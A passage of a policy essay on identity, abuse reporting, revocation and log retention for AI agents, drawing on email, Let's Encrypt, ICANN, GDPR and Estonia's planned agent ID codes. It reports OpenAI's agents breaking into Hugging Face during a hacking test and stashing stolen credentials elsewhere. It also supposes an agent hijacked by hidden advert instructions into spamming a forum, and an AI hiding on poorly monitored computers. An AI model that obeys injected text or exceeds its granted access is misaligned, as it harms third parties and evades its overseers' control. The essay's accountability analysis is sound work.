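Ibonon is meant to allow a quick decision based on several kinds of evidence, which doesn't require one body to hold all of it. Ana's agent could show the clinic a credential from an issuer and a current statement from a separate scorer about the reliability of the deployer's software. The clinic could check both signatures in a fraction of a second, and neither the issuer nor the scorer would learn that she had been there.

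## Stopping abusive agents: who reports, who blocks, who revokes

An agent with a valid credential and a good record can still become abusive an hour after a service admits it. Suppose Ana's agent, while looking for flats, reads an advert with hidden instructions and starts posting a cryptocurrency promotion on a housing forum 30 times a minute. The forum knows the agent only by a pairwise pseudonym, 71be, and Ana doesn't know about the posts.

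### From the first complaint to the shutdown

The response follows the order that Chan and colleagues sketched in 2024, with a warning to other services at the end:

| Step | Who acts | What they need | Do they need Ana's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the spam | Forum | Its own logs | No |
| Block the agent | Forum | The pseudonym 71be | No |
| Report it | Forum | The deployer's address and copies of the signed requests | No |
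| Investigate | Deployer | The agent's log and the account it belongs to | No, an account number is enough |
| Shut it down | Deployer | Control of the agent and its keys | No, only a way to contact her |
| Warn others | Deployer | The address of the harmful advert, or a list of services the agent used | No |

The forum should block only 71be. Blocking the deployer's internet addresses or everything the deployer signs would also lock out thousands of its other customers.

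An abuse report has to contain enough detail for a stranger to act on. A useful complaint about a domain name gives the exact page, the type of abuse, timestamps, screenshots and whether the abuse is continuing, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a guide by the registrar NiceNIC for its customers. To report an agent, the forum would send the agent's pseudonym, the times and the signed requests, which the forum could not have forged.

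In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues want agents as well as people to file reports, because a deployer can't see what its agent's messages do to somebody else's agent. But agents can also write convincing false reports, and an attacker could send thousands of them to distract investigators from a real incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that anyone filing a report might have to prove they are a real person, which they could do without giving their name.

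The deployer finds the account by looking for an agent that posted those messages at those times. It reads the log, sees the hidden instructions, pauses the agent and tells Ana. The forum deletes the posts. Chan and colleagues call undoing an agent's actions in this way a rollback, and warn that if rollbacks are too easy, users and developers will supervise their agents less carefully. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium.

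Here the most useful warning is about the advert, since other agents may read it too. A deliberate spammer, such as the scammer whose agent sent fake viewing requests to 100 landlords under 100 pseudonyms, is harder to deal with. Once the landlords complain, the deployer can combine the complaints and tell each landlord which pseudonym to refuse. If the scammer uses several deployers, an issuer that holds the key to the pseudonyms can do the same.

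This sequence depends on a deployer that responds to reports. Some deployers won't, and people who run their own agents have no deployer. For those agents, reports from whoever dealt with them may be the only information available, and Chan and colleagues leave open which organisation should respond. Somebody above the deployer may therefore need the power to revoke. Revoking means withdrawing a credential or registration so that services in general stop accepting it.

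### What Drake and Hadfield would revoke

Under Drake's May draft, nobody can revoke an identity, because it is a permanent record that the agent exists. The draft allows three narrower kinds of revocation:

- **A device.** The registrar cancels the link between an agent and its hardware if the hardware is lost, compromised or retired. The agent can enrol new hardware and keep its identifier.
- **A name.** The registrar can disable an agent's public name, for instance because nobody renewed it, or retire it permanently after a dispute. The agent keeps its identifier.
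- **Trust in an issuer.** A service can stop accepting everything a particular issuer signs, for example after a thief steals the issuer's key. All the agents enrolled there then fail the check until they move to another issuer.

None of these is designed to punish spam. Even cancelling a device takes time to work, because tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. At 30 posts a minute, an agent could post up to 150 more times with a five-minute token, or 1,800 with a one-hour token, on a forum that hadn't blocked it.

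*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes making agents' registration revocable. The law would require anyone who deals with an agent to check that its registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the law or didn't meet safety requirements, the authorities could revoke its registration. Businesses would then have to stop dealing with it, so registration would work as an off-switch.

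Drake's position is strongest where people disagree or make mistakes. If the forum wrongly blocks Ana's agent, she loses access to the forum but not to the clinic. No single body can exclude her everywhere, and a real offender can't escape its record by getting struck off and enrolling again. This approach tends to fail by letting an offender continue even when everyone can identify it. If 1,000 forums each block it after 20 posts, it still publishes 20,000 posts in total.

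Hadfield's strongest argument is that one decision protects all of those forums, including small ones that can't detect spam themselves. It also gives deployers a strong reason to build careful agents, since an agent that nobody may deal with is of little use. The typical error is to strike off an agent wrongly, which cuts it off from every service at once. A mistake about the forum would also cut Ana's agent off from the clinic, the recruiter and the landlord. If the registration identified Ana rather than one agent, all her agents would be cut off. A government could also revoke someone's registration to silence them.

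The check also creates a privacy risk. Hadfield suggests that buyers of AI models might verify registration at every call. If services did the same for agents, the register would receive a list of Ana's errands, as an issuer does when services check credentials with it live. Services could avoid this by downloading lists of revoked credentials and checking them locally.

The two proposals conflict less if the register keeps the record permanently and suspends only the permission to act. A suspension can also cover only some actions. For example, Ana's agent could be stopped from posting in public but still manage her appointments.

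### Email: separate standards, shared gatekeepers

Email is the longest-running precedent for Drake's separation of identity from abuse response. With DKIM, a standard published in 2007, a sending server signs each message with a key listed under its domain name. The signature shows which domain takes responsibility for the message, but not whether the message is spam, since spammers can sign their mail too. Blocking depends on separate lists run by organisations such as Spamhaus, and receiving servers can consult or ignore these lists.

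Blocklists can also block innocent senders. In the early 2000s, the anonymous operators of a list called SPEWS included spammers' innocent network neighbours to put pressure on the internet providers they shared, and published no address for appeals. But mail server operators could stop using a bad list and still authenticate senders.

In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep spam complaints low. The standards for the two are still separate after nearly twenty years, but a few mailbox companies now apply both tests when deciding whether to accept mail. A sender that Gmail rejects can still reach people elsewhere, although for many businesses that hardly makes up for losing Gmail users. The same could happen with agent identity if a few large platforms came to decide which agents were acceptable.

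### Let's Encrypt: a concession that ended

Let's Encrypt issues free certificates that let browsers confirm they have reached the right domain and encrypt the connection. Critics worried that certificates would make phishing sites look legitimate. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, set out why the organisation, which he directed, didn't want to police content:

- A certificate issuer sees very little of what a site publishes, and a page can change much faster than the issuer can issue or revoke a certificate.
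- Attackers can go to whichever issuer is least strict, so the best issuer's checks matter less than the worst one's.
- As certificates become essential, a mistaken refusal can take a legitimate site offline, and the issuer becomes a censor.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless agreed to refuse certificates to sites on Google's Safe Browsing list, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks entirely. The pressure continued in March 2017, when Sophos News (2017) discussed a projection that Let's Encrypt would issue more than 35,000 "PayPal" certificates by the end of the year. Lynch (2017), who did the underlying research, pointed out that this broke no rules, since the industry's baseline requirements didn't forbid certificates for phishing sites.

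The concession also let one organisation's mistake spread to another. A site owner complained in *Google and Certbot (Letsencrypt)* (2018) that Google had wrongly flagged his domain and that some of his certificates then lapsed for a day. He had put off renewing them, hoping Google would notice its error, so he was partly responsible for the delay. But he expected the lapse would make it even harder to convince anyone his sites were safe.

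Let's Encrypt dropped the check on 10 January 2019, explaining that its certificates only protect data in transit and that it can't accurately judge whether a site's content is safe. Its policy also rules out revoking certificates because of reported phishing or malware, and *Misused certificates* directs complaints to Google and Microsoft instead.

So the separation became stricter under pressure. That was possible because browsers already warned users about dangerous sites, and did it better than certificate issuers. Refusing a certificate also achieved little in 2015, because visitors would notice only a missing padlock icon.

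### ICANN: a duty that keeps growing

Domain registrars can block abuse far more effectively, since suspending a name can make a site unreachable for almost everyone. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registry operators to act on actionable evidence of phishing, malware, botnets and a few related harms. They must act "promptly" to "stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse, in the wording quoted by DNSRF. Spam counts only if it delivers one of those harms, so the posts by Ana's agent probably wouldn't qualify.

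In the first two years ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, according to NiceNIC. In about 66% of them a registrar or registry operator stopped the abuse, and in another 8% it disrupted the abuse, often because the domain's owner had been hacked. The investigations directly covered more than 25,000 domains. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports that one registry rebuilt its systems after a formal warning and then caught over 450,000 malicious names in a few months. These figures show that the duty made companies act, but people may not have received less phishing, because criminals can register new names.

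Formal penalties are rare. ICANN issued four public breach notices in the first twenty months under the new rules. On 27 August 2026 it ended Trustname's accreditation after months of trying to make the registrar act on phishing reports, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). Unpaid fees are a more common problem. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) shows that they were the main failing of the eleven registrars that received termination notices in April. When ICANN removes a registrar, it normally moves the customers' domain names to another one. An agent register would need a similar procedure, or withdrawing trust from a bad issuer would strand its honest customers.

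Complaints about abuse rose by about 52% in the year to January 2026, and ICANN can't act on most of them. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN the same day, before the registrars could investigate. ICANN staff still had to check every case. If agents filed the reports, this problem would be much larger.

The duty has also expanded. In April 2026 ICANN announced quarterly reviews of the five to seven companies where its data suggests abuse is most concentrated or slowest to end (*Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework*, 2026). Another proposal could make registrars investigate a customer's other domains after one abuse report, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026). The same rule for agents would require somebody to keep a list of all of Ana's agents, and one hijacked agent would put the rest under suspicion.

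Protection for people whom registrars suspend by mistake is developing more slowly. In 2025 NetBeacon proposed a right to challenge such decisions, alongside the check on a customer's other domains. ICANN's policy council started formal work on the check but not on the general right, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's committee of governments. GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1* (2026) shows, however, that the working group on the check is considering remedies for people harmed by it.

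Taken with the other two cases, this suggests pressure falls on whoever can cut off abusers most effectively. Let's Encrypt could refuse because it had little power to do so and browsers had more. If the law made every service check one agent register, that register would have more power to cut off abusers than any domain registrar, and a promise to handle only identity would be hard to keep.

### Why most automatic flags would be wrong

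Whoever holds the switch will want software to help decide when to use it. Suppose that 1,000 of a million agents are abusive, and that a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 abusive agents | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 honest agents | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flags, or 9%, are right. Honest agents outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even a very accurate detector flags more honest agents than abusive ones. If the detector runs every month and its errors fall at random, it will flag about 113,500 honest agents at least once in a year.

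There are about ten wrong flags for each right one, so a flag alone justifies an action only if stopping an abusive agent prevents more than ten times the harm that the action does to an honest one. Slowing an agent's posts for an hour could easily meet that standard, but revoking its identity rarely would. If each agent uses 50 services, local blocks would cut off each of the 9,990 wrongly flagged honest agents from one service, while revocation would cut 499,500 connections.

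A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to flagged agents, would leave about 980 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. But this works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Both will probably flag an agent that writes to 40 landlords in one evening for a desperate tenant.

So the people behind the honest agents need a way back:

- **Notice.** Ana can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. The notice should tell her which act caused the flag and who made the decision.
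- **Appeal.** If 90% of the wrongly flagged appeal and a person spends 15 minutes on each case, that takes about 2,250 hours, a little over a year's work for one employee. This is affordable for a register with a million agents. Ana can appeal under her pseudonym, just as she can challenge a reputation file.
- **Expiry.** The other 10%, or 999 honest agents, would stay blocked forever unless the block ended by itself. After 30 days some offenders would return too, but the detector would catch 99% of them again.

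Actions with wider reach should require more evidence. The forum can block 71be on suspicion, and the deployer can pause the agent while reading the log. A register should suspend an agent everywhere only for serious harm, for a fixed period, and after a person has reviewed the evidence. In an emergency, it could suspend the agent first, as long as a person reviews the evidence within hours.

### Blocking someone without knowing who they are

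Pairwise pseudonyms let the forum recognise an offender who returns. Stronger anonymous credentials, which make every visit look new, seem to rule that out. In 2007 Patrick Tsang and colleagues showed how a service could still block an anonymous visitor, with a design called BLAC. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The issuer certifies a secret number *x* for each person without seeing it.
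2. At each visit, the agent's software picks a new number *b*, computes *t* = *b*^*x*, and gives the service the pair (*b*, *t*) as a ticket.
3. If the visitor misbehaves, the service puts that ticket on a blocklist.
4. At every later visit, the software gives a zero-knowledge proof that its secret has been certified and didn't produce any ticket on the list.

In a small example, Ana's secret is 3, and each ticket contains a number *b* and the remainder when *b*³ is divided by 23. On her agent's first visit *b* is 2, so the ticket is (2, 8). On the next visit *b* is 3, and 27 leaves a remainder of 4, so the ticket is (3, 4). If the forum blocks (2, 8), Ana's software can no longer give the proof, because 2³ is 8. Someone whose secret is 5 can still give it, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret or tell that the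 tickets belong together.

The landlords in the earlier example could share such a list. Once one of them added a ticket from the scammer's agent, the other 99 could refuse the agent without learning who it was or where else it had been. Ana's software can also compare her secret with the list, so she can privately find out whether someone has blocked her and which visit caused it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. In BLAC, the service's work grows in proportion to the length of the list. If one entry took a millisecond to check, a list of 1,000 would add a second to every visit, and a list of a million would add nearly 17 minutes. SNARKBlock, which Michael Rosenberg, Mary Maller and Ian Miers published in 2022, makes the service's work grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds very little. The visitor's software still has to cover every entry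 in its proof, which is easier for an agent on a deployer's servers than for one on an old phone. But it can prepare most of the proof in advance and redo only the parts for sections of the list that have changed.

The scheme works only if each person gets one secret, and even then a spammer who rents ten people's identities gets ten chances. A blocklist used by every service would also be another way to shut someone out everywhere, and a mistaken entry would do that to Ana without anyone knowing whom they had excluded. SNARKBlock limits that damage by letting each service choose which lists to combine. Anonymous blocking can't compensate victims, such as a tenant who paid a deposit to the scammer's agent and needs to know whom to sue.

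## Choosing who holds the behaviour records, and for how long

A tenant who wants her deposit back from a scammer needs evidence of what the scammer's agent did, so somebody must have kept a behaviour record. For an honest person like Ana, the same kind of record is a diary of her errands. Eight kinds of holder could keep it:

| Holder | What it sees | What it could gain | What a breach exposes | Who can compel it | Can a victim get evidence? |
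|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Every errand and Ana's instructions | Product data, advertising, customers who can't easily leave | Everything, for every customer | Courts and police | Yes, if it kept the log and cooperates |
| Each service | Its own dealings with the agent | Customer profiles | Those dealings | Courts and police | Yes, about those dealings |
| Issuer | Ana's identity and often which services she used | Risk data to sell | Names and lists of services | Courts, police and any supervisor | Who was responsible, but not what happened |
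| Reputation bureau | Reports from many services | Scores to sell | Patterns across services | Courts, police and credit regulators | A pattern, but rarely proof of one act |
| Neutral third party | Whatever others deposit | Fees | The deposits, unless encrypted | Courts and police | Yes, under its release rules |
| State body | Whatever the law sends it | Help with tax, policing and planning | Records on much of a population | The state itself | Depends on the law |
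| Ana's own device | Her own errands | Nothing beyond her own use | One person's records | A court, or police with a search power | Only if she kept them |
| Public blockchain | Whatever anyone writes to it | Anyone can mine it | Its contents are already public | Nobody needs to | Yes, if someone can link the entry to a person |

### The case for each holder

Only the deployer can log what Ana's agent had read and what it held in memory, so only the deployer can explain why it booked two appointments. Chan adds that some harm becomes recognisable only long after it happens, so live monitoring misses it. He also warns that whoever collects this information could spy on users or sell their data. He suggests logging only in high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool but not what it sent or received. The second remedy would help Ana less than most people,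 because the name of a fertility clinic reveals most of what the booking would.

A court can override a deployer's promise to delete logs. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order covered millions of people with no connection to the lawsuit and lasted more than four months.

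Leaving records with the services adds no new observer, since the clinic, for example, already needs to know about the booking. But a landlord who has wrongly kept a deposit has a reason to get rid of the record, and a small business may never have made one. Individual services also can't see patterns across services. If a cheat takes €20 from each of 1,000 shops, each shop sees only a trivial loss. A reputation bureau that receives all the reports can see the €20,000 fraud, but only if some identifier connects them, and that identifier also lets the bureau build the same profile of Ana.

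Issuers argue that auditors must be able to find out which identity check supported a credential. This is a good reason to keep records of checks for years, but a weak reason to keep a list of where Ana's agent used the credential.

A neutral third party is most useful for holding the records when the deployer is the defendant or has gone bankrupt. Riley Hughes, who runs the identity company Trinsic, wants "verifiable records of who acted, under what authority, and on whose behalf", according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. His company supports the Legal Context Protocol, a standard from the American Arbitration Association that lets agents check the terms of a deal, each side's consent and the procedure for disputes. The association would be a natural candidate to hold the records because it has settled commercial disputes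 for a century. But its protocol works without an intermediary or a blockchain, and any organisation with a web server can adopt it.

A state body can outlast any company, give victims free access and answer to a parliament for how it uses the records. The danger is that it belongs to the same state as the police and tax officials who want to read them. In Estonia, for example, the justice minister cut off the financial intelligence unit's access to bank statements through a state system in 2025, after the Chancellor of Justice, an independent constitutional watchdog, found that the access had no proper legal basis. Parliament has since passed a law to restore it, according to *Riigikogu kiitis heaks muudatused, millega RAB peaks tagasi saama kaotatud õigused*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR. The unit may request a statement only for a specific case and only if it can't get the information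 another way. It must document its reasons, and the data protection authority will regularly check the requests. The finance minister called the interruption of more than a year disproportionate and said officials had only ever made justified requests, but an outsider would have found that hard to check without a record of the reasons for each one.

Keeping the records on Ana's own device gives nobody else a reason to use them. A thief who wanted records of a million people's errands would have to break into a million phones. But a scammer whose records were on his own device would delete the evidence against himself. Records on a principal's device can therefore support the principal's own complaints, but the principal's victims can't rely on them.

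Supporters of blockchains value them because no holder can secretly change an entry. Autheo, a blockchain company, argues that a database log is only an administrative record, while a cryptographic proof on a blockchain is evidence. It cites Estonia's use of KSI, which produces a timestamped proof whenever a government record changes. But KSI holds only hashes, and the records themselves stay in ordinary databases. Courts also routinely accept ordinary business logs as evidence. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true.

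People who run their own agents have no outside deployer to keep a log. Chan suggests that cloud companies could watch for unusually heavy use of computing power, and that services such as banks could demand proof that an agent keeps logs. Monitoring computing power would reveal very little about an agent that books appointments, so for most errands the only independent record is the one kept by the service the agent uses.

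### Receipts that both sides keep

A service's record becomes much better evidence if the service and the agent both sign it:

1. Ana's agent signs its request, *m*, with the key it uses only at the clinic, and sends the clinic *m* and the signature *s*.
2. The clinic makes the booking and writes a receipt, *r*, containing *m*, *s*, the result and the time.
3. The clinic signs *r* and sends a copy to Ana's phone.

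Neither side can alter the receipt without invalidating a signature. If Ana or the clinic deletes their copy, the other still has one. A victim can prove what the agent requested without asking the deployer for anything.

Receipts still leave two gaps. A dishonest service can refuse to issue one, so for anything valuable the agent should get the receipt before it pays. And if the deployer holds the agent's keys, the receipt proves that the deployer's system sent the request, but not that Ana wanted it. For serious acts, the request should also contain an approval that Ana signed on her phone.

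A third party could strengthen the evidence without reading it by storing a hash of each receipt and the time the hash arrived, which would later show that the receipt existed by then. The hash has to include a salt, because someone could otherwise find the booking by hashing every possibility. With 1,000 clinics, 365 days and 48 half-hour slots a day, there are 17.5 million combinations of clinic and time, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds.

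### Ana's week under two arrangements

Suppose the clinic now has Ana's name, as the landlord already did, and the agent used a different pseudonym with each service. In the first arrangement, the deployer keeps every log, and the services keep only the bookings and enquiries they need for their work. In the second, the deployer deletes its log of each errand once the errand is finished, and each service keeps its own signed receipt.

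| Holder | All logs at the deployer | Receipts at the services |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Ana's name, her instructions and all three errands | Her name and account, but no finished errands |
| Clinic | An appointment in Ana's name | The same, plus a receipt for 9c41 |
| Recruiter | An enquiry without a name | The same, plus a receipt for 2be8 |
| Landlord | A viewing in Ana's name | The same, plus a receipt for d07a |
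| Issuer | Ana's name and the key behind her pseudonyms | The same |
| Ana's phone | Nothing | Copies of all three receipts |

Under the first arrangement, the deployer can reconstruct the week by itself, so a thief, a court or a curious employee needs access to only one company to do the same.

Under the second arrangement, only Ana can reconstruct the whole week alone. The clinic and the landlord can match their records by her name, but those cover only two of the three errands. To add the third, they need the recruiter's receipt and the issuer's key, so reconstructing the week without her takes all four parties.

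That count holds only if the issuer doesn't record where it sends tokens. If it keeps such a list, as KYAPay requires, it can reconstruct the outline of the week by itself, and the second arrangement loses much of its value. The deployer also still handles every errand as it happens. Deleting old logs protects Ana's past errands, but the deployer can start recording new ones if it changes its policy or receives a court order.

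Receipts may also leak more often. Suppose Ana's 200 errands a year are spread evenly over 50 services, and that in any year the deployer has a 1% chance of a complete breach and each service has a 5% chance, because small firms have weaker security. These rates are invented:

| | All logs at the deployer | Receipts at the services |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errands exposed in a year | 2 | 10 |
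| Chance that at least one errand is exposed | 1% | 92% |
| Chance that the whole year is exposed at once | 1% | Practically zero |

For a personal agent, the second arrangement is better as long as the receipts contain no more than a dispute would require. Fewer errands would leak if the deployer held the records, but the deployer's log already links Ana's errands together under her name. A stranger would learn very little from a leaked receipt with a pseudonym and a viewing time. Breaches at services will also expose some bookings under either arrangement.

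### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people mostly watch, launched in late January 2026. Within days, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read its database. Its public code contained a database key, which is normal for the software it used, but its operators had not set the rules limiting what visitors could do with that key.

The database held login keys for about 1.5 million agents, some 35,000 email addresses and more than 4,000 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to other companies' services. The database also linked agents to their owners, and Wiz counted about 17,000 owners, with an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz, but at least one other researcher had found it independently.

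Visitors could change Moltbook's database as well as read it. Anyone could have taken over an agent's account or edited its posts, so the forum's records would be poor evidence against an owner accused of something his agent wrote. Signatures made with keys that Moltbook didn't hold would have exposed such edits.

The Moltbook leak shows how much damage can result from one table that lists agents beside their owners' email addresses. If the forum had stored a pseudonym for each owner and left the email addresses with a separate issuer, the same mistake would have exposed the agents' conversations but not the list of owners' addresses. The leak doesn't show how often agent databases fail, and Moltbook was a hastily built site with much weaker security than a bank's.

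### Retention rules that point in different directions

The average number of records that a holder has at any time is the number of new records per day multiplied by the number of days it keeps them. With 200 errands a year, a holder that deletes after one day has 200/365, or about half an errand, on file. To compare four rules, the table assumes that each applies to every errand, which none of them does:

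| Rule | What it covers | How long | Ana's errands on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's draft | A registrar's token logs | At most 24 hours | 0.5 |
| EU AI Act | Logs from high-risk AI systems | At least six months | 100 or more |
| EU bank rules | Customer checks and transactions | Five years after the customer leaves | 2,000 when a customer of ten years leaves |
| Public blockchain | Whatever anyone writes to it | For as long as the blockchain exists | 200 more each year |

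The six-month rule applies to logs controlled by companies that supply high-risk AI systems and by organisations that use them. Ana's agent probably doesn't count as high-risk when it looks for a flat, but the software the recruiter uses to filter applicants does. Banks must keep these logs with their other regulatory records, which can mean keeping them for much longer than six months. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not change the six-month minimum.

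These rules conflict less than the table suggests, because one sets a maximum for an issuer and two set minimums for other businesses. They do conflict if one company takes on several of these roles. A bank that issued agent IDs would have to keep its payment records for years, and might keep the token logs in the same system for just as long for convenience. Storing each kind of record separately, with its own deletion date, would avoid this. Copies need deletion dates too. Drake's draft has registry operators deposit a snapshot of their data every day so that someone else can take over if an operator is compromised. Token logs should stay out of those snapshots, because the copies could otherwise outlast the 24-hour limit.

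Victims need offenders to stay traceable for more than 24 hours. In the break-in described in *How to Count AIs*, the FBI arrives three months after the event. But an issuer can delete its token logs and still trace an offender if it keeps its customer list and the key used to generate the pseudonyms. It doesn't need a record of which services each agent has used. It computes the pseudonym each customer would have at the service that complained and looks for a match with the one the service reported, which takes about a second for a million customers.

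A sensible schedule would keep token logs for a day and signed receipts for as long as someone can reasonably dispute the transaction. That might be a month for a flat viewing and several years for a large purchase. Services needn't keep identifiable browsing records after any spam check is over. When someone complains, the holder should freeze the records of the disputed act and let the rest expire as usual.

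### What European data protection law requires

Three rules in the GDPR bear directly on whoever holds these records:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If Ana's deployer keeps a log to settle disputes, it can't simply decide to sell advertising based on her clinic visits.
- **Storage limitation.** It may keep data in a form that identifies her only for as long as the purpose requires. The law doesn't set a number of months, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it.
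- **Erasure.** Ana can have data about her deleted in several situations, for instance when the company no longer needs it. She can't insist on this if another law requires the company to keep the data or if somebody needs it for a legal claim.

The last exception protects the tenant by stopping a scammer from using the right to erasure to destroy evidence against him. It doesn't let a company keep everyone's records forever in case someone sues.

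These rules are hard to apply to public blockchains, which have no way to delete records. In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on this. It generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with the GDPR's principles. It treats encrypted and hashed personal data as personal data in most cases, and doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. If a blockchain wasn't designed to allow erasure, complying with a request might mean deleting the whole blockchain.

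The Board prefers designs that keep the data off the blockchain and put only a proof on it. With the salted hashes described above, deleting both the receipt and the salt leaves a string that nobody can connect with Ana's booking. This works only if the rest of the entry doesn't identify her. If the same account paid for all her entries, anyone could still link them to each other.

Regulators have so far mostly applied the existing principles to agents. In January 2026 the UK's regulator, the ICO, warned that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly to cover open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs. It also named the concentration of personal information in assistants as a risk. The following month, Spain's regulator published guidance that recommends keeping an agent's memories for different tasks separate and limiting how long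 it stores them. Separating the memories would also make erasure practical. Without it, a deployer might have to delete the whole agent when Ana wants only the clinic visit erased.

If Ana keeps the receipts on her own phone for private use, the GDPR doesn't apply to her as their holder. It still applies to a deployer that stores a backup it can read, which is a good reason to encrypt the backup with a key that only Ana has.

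### What governments plan to hold

Estonia has gone further than most governments. Its prime minister backed "AI ID codes" in June, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). The codes would give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data without changing it or making payments up to a fixed amount, so that people wouldn't have to give it access to everything.

The design has since become narrower. Companies were originally going to be able to register agents too, but at first only private individuals will, with one agent each. Registration is voluntary. The agent doesn't get the kind of personal identification code people have, and the person remains responsible for what it does, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. Services could look up an agent's code in a central database to check whom it is acting for, according to ERR News'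 *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026), and parliament has to pass it before it can take effect. Its stated aim is to make an agent's actions secure, verifiable and attributable to a specific person, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026).

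A database that only links codes to people holds no record of what their agents do. Those records would build up in the systems where agents use their codes. Estonia's state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools already file their records under the same eleven-digit personal code, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes the code as an address and not a lock, because knowing someone's code doesn't let anybody act as that person. This protects well against impersonation but not against profiling. If the clinic and the landlord both log Ana's agent code, they can join their records without impersonating anyone.

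Estonia does have an unusual safeguard for records the state holds. Since 2017 a "data tracker" has let people see which agencies have looked at their data, and it has exposed several cases of misuse. Agencies take part voluntarily, and 22 databases are connected so far. A separate bill would make participation compulsory and add about 300 more, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*. The requirement would also cover the police and the security service, though people under investigation would find out about lookups only after the case had ended. Ana could use the tracker to see whether an official had looked up her agent's records in a connected database, but not whether a landlord had compared his logs with a recruiter's.

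Critics say the agent bill is premature. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the October version dangerous because registering an agent achieves little unless the agent can also authenticate itself as securely as a person can with an ID card. Kivipuur, in *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, objects that nobody has assessed the bill's effects on data protection. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the law obliges nobody to do anything, and that the government can drop the plan if the technology proves too complicated or expensive. But a voluntary code could become hard to avoid if banks and clinics started asking for it, so parliament should settle what services may log under the code before many people have one.

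Other governments have mostly left the records with businesses. In its January 2026 framework, Singapore asks organisations that use agents to monitor and log what the agents do. The US standards agency NIST began work in February on how organisations identify and authorise their own agents, without proposing a national database of agents.

With the EU's digital identity wallets, which member states must offer by the end of 2026, the user holds the log. A wallet must show its user which services she has shared data with and what she shared, and make it easy to ask those services to delete the data. The company or agency that provides the wallet may collect only the information about her use that it needs to run the service. Lawmakers designed the log for people who present their own documents, but Ana's wallet could also keep her agent's receipts there.

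## Setting the conditions for revealing who is behind an agent

A signed receipt can prove what an agent did, but a victim who wants to sue also needs the name of whoever is behind it. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, two companies had to find out who was behind the agents without any agent ID scheme.

### How two companies traced the Hugging Face break-in

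The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected it and used AI to reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but still didn't know which AI model had carried it out.

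OpenAI's technical report gives the next steps:

- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
- **19 July.** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up that account and the name of an OpenAI server.

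On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking ability. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face knew what the intruders had done, and OpenAI had evidence of who they were. The companies found the source by matching the credentials, account and server name across their records. They traced it quickly because OpenAI investigated its own alert and then contacted the victim. Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to trace, for example if a criminal covers their tracks or an AI with no human principal hides on poorly monitored computers.

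An ID scheme might not have sped up this case. An agent that breaks in has no reason to show its credential, and these agents had used other people's accounts, so an ID attached to one of those accounts would have identified an innocent person. IDs are more useful against an agent that deals with its victims openly, such as one that takes a tenant's deposit and disappears.

### Does a victim need a name?

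*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the July 2026 paper on China's national identity layer, argues that only attribution has legal force. Attribution here means a reliable, legally controlled way to trace a harmful act to a specific person or company. Victims can't learn whom to sue just from watching an agent, a bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone, and preventive measures always miss some harm.

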